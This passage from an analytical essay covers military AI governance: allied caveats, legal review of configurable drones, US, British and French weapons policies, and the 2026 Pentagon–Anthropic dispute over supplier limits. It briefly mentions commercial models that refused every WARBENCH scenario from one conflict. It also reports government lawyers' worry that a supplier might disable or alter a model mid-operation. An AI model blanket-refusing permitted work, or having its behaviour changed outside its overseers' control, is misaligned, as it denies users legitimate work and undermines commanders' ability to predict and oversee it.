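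A reasonable compromise is to apply a state's caveat only to what that state contributes. State A's caveat would then cover its own drones, its bases and attacks that rely on its data. State B's drone could still attack the convoy if the drone's own sensors found it. But withholding data can make an attack worse. If A's radar detects an ambulance joining the convoy, A should tell B even if it opposes the strike. The caveat should therefore limit the use of A's data to start an attack but not to call one off.

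The switch also complicates the legal review. Türkiye insisted in September that each state carries out reviews according to its own obligations. The same drone can behave differently under State A's settings than under State B's, so a review of one version doesn't cover the other. Ten rules that can each be on or off give 1,024 possible versions. The allies need to review only the versions they will use, but they must also ensure that nobody can switch to an unreviewed version in flight.

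A smaller ally may struggle even with its own review. Türkiye said that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data. A government that buys a drone without either can test how it behaves, but can't easily find out whose judgments shaped that behavior.

### What governments have published

For its own forces, a government has the most authority of anyone in this chain, and several governments have published principles for using it.

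The Pentagon adopted its five AI principles in February 2020, on the advice of a board drawn largely from technology companies and universities. The responsibility principle requires people to exercise appropriate judgment and care, and the governability principle requires that they be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A separate directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve some kinds before development and again before use.

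The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, by contrast, tells the armed forces to adopt AI much faster and treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. It also orders officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services within 180 days. A supplier that accepts such a term can't use its own policies to rule out a military use that the law allows.

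The two documents can coexist, because the principles restrict the Pentagon and the contract term restricts its suppliers. Together they concentrate authority in the Pentagon, because any restraint beyond the law has to come from there. The Pentagon wrote the principles and the directive and can change both without asking Congress. "Lawful" also means lawful as the American government reads the law, and the government has never published a value of V, the number of civilian deaths it would accept to be certain of stopping the convoy.

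France and Britain have made more specific commitments about the human role, though both depend on definitions.

| Policy | Main commitment on weapons | May the drone fire the missile without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| US AI principles, 2020 | Appropriate judgment and care by personnel | Probably, if a commander set suitable limits |
| US AI strategy, 2026 | Suppliers must allow any lawful use | Yes as far as the supplier is concerned, if the strike is lawful |
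| British AI policy, 2022 | Context-appropriate human involvement | Depends on what the context requires |
| French ethics committee, 2021 | No fully autonomous lethal weapons | Probably, within limits set by a commander |

The French entry may look surprising because Florence Parly, then the defence minister, said in 2019 that France would not entrust decisions over life and death to a fully autonomous machine. Her ministry's ethics committee later applied "fully autonomous" to weapons that could change their own operating rules without any human assessment of the situation. It accepted "partially autonomous" weapons, which may identify and engage targets within a framework that a commander has fixed. A drone that operates as ordered in a marked zone seems to be partially autonomous in this sense.

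So three governments with rather different rhetoric might all let the drone fire. Their principles would matter more if each government stated which decisions a commander may make before launch and which must wait until someone has seen the target. A programmer can implement a rule like that, but not the words "appropriate" or "context-appropriate" alone.

### A supplier that adds its own limits

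Companies have set limits on military AI for years. In 2018, after employee protests, Google left the Pentagon's Maven project and pledged not to build AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025. A board can abandon a principle even more easily than a state can leave a treaty, so companies may not reliably protect civilians where governments don't.

The most serious dispute so far is between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had been working under a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and its terms excluded fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, refused. He said current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that using them this way would put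 soldiers and civilians at risk, though he allowed that the country might come to need autonomous weapons.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. In March the Pentagon formally designated it as one twice, under different procurement laws. Congress wrote those laws mainly for suppliers that an adversary might use to spy on or sabotage government systems.

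Pentagon officials said they had no plans for the uses that Anthropic feared, but that no company could dictate the terms on which the armed forces make operational decisions. In court, government lawyers added that a company with strong views about its red lines could be a security risk, because it might disable its model or change how it behaves during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not access a model already running on the government's classified networks. It also argued that the government was punishing it for disagreeing in public.

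In August 2026 a court ruled against one of the two designations, and in September an appeals court upheld the other. Both cases concerned the government's powers over procurement, and a judge can rule on such a designation without deciding whether a supplier was right to set limits.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's announcement, accepting the use of its models for all lawful purposes. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the government decides when human control is needed. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later policy change wouldn't loosen it. If that reading holds, the company has made the government's existing limits a contractual duty without adding any values of its own.

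### May a company be stricter than the law?

The Pentagon's case rests mainly on democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a budget or forbid a weapon, but neither soldiers nor citizens can vote out a company's directors. Nobody expects a missile's maker to approve its targets. Another objection is practical. A drone may contain software from a dozen suppliers, and if each adds its own prohibitions, the armed forces face the strictest-ally problem again, this time with suppliers.

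Anthropic's side can answer that a refusal to sell isn't a veto, because the government can buy from someone else, as it promptly did. A supplier's limit also resembles a national rule that is stricter than IHL, because it can only rule out attacks. The supplier may also know better than the buyer how its product fails.

Language model suppliers differ from missile makers because training gives a model tendencies that influence which strikes it recommends or refuses. The commercial models that refused every *WARBENCH* scenario from the Arab-Israeli conflict had such tendencies, whether or not any customer wanted them. A contract for "any lawful use" removes the supplier's written policy but not the values already in the model.

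Amodei's argument about reliability is easier to assess than either side's claims about authority, because it can be tested. Return to the convoy, with a civilian and a soldier counted equally. If the vehicles really are an enemy convoy, the missile leaves an expected 1.6 deaths and holding fire leaves 2, so firing saves 0.4 lives. Suppose the model sometimes mistakes a civilian convoy for a military one, and that each such strike kills 10 people. If q is the share of identified convoys that are really civilian, firing saves lives on average only when

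0.4 × (1 − q) > 10 × q

which means that q must be below about 3.8 per cent. A supplier that believes its model's error rate is 10 per cent has a good reason to refuse, and a ministry whose tests show 1 per cent has a good reason to object. The sum doesn't determine whether a strike is lawful, since an attacker must still verify each target. But it does show that part of the quarrel is about a number that neither side needs a moral theory to measure. Independent tests, of the kind DARPA is trying to develop, would help more than another exchange of statements.

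The rest of the dispute is about who decides once the number is known. The Pentagon has the stronger claim over weapons already in service, and Anthropic over what it chooses to sell. A commander has to know beforehand what a drone will do, and a legal review is worthless if the supplier can change the drone's behaviour afterwards. But if a government could force a company to supply weapons software in peacetime, on terms the company considers dangerous, it would also lose an early warning about products that don't work.

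Neither claim requires a supply-chain designation. The Pentagon could have freed itself from Anthropic's limits at once by ending the contract. Designating the company a risk has to be justified by the danger of interference, and the two sides gave conflicting accounts of what Anthropic could technically do.

A better contract would make the supplier declare every restriction before the sale, including any trained into the model, and would forbid changes without the state's consent. The ministry could then test the restrictions, adopt them as its own policy or refuse the product. If it adopted a rule against firing beside hospitals, a minister would have to answer for that rule, even if an engineer at the company had devised it.
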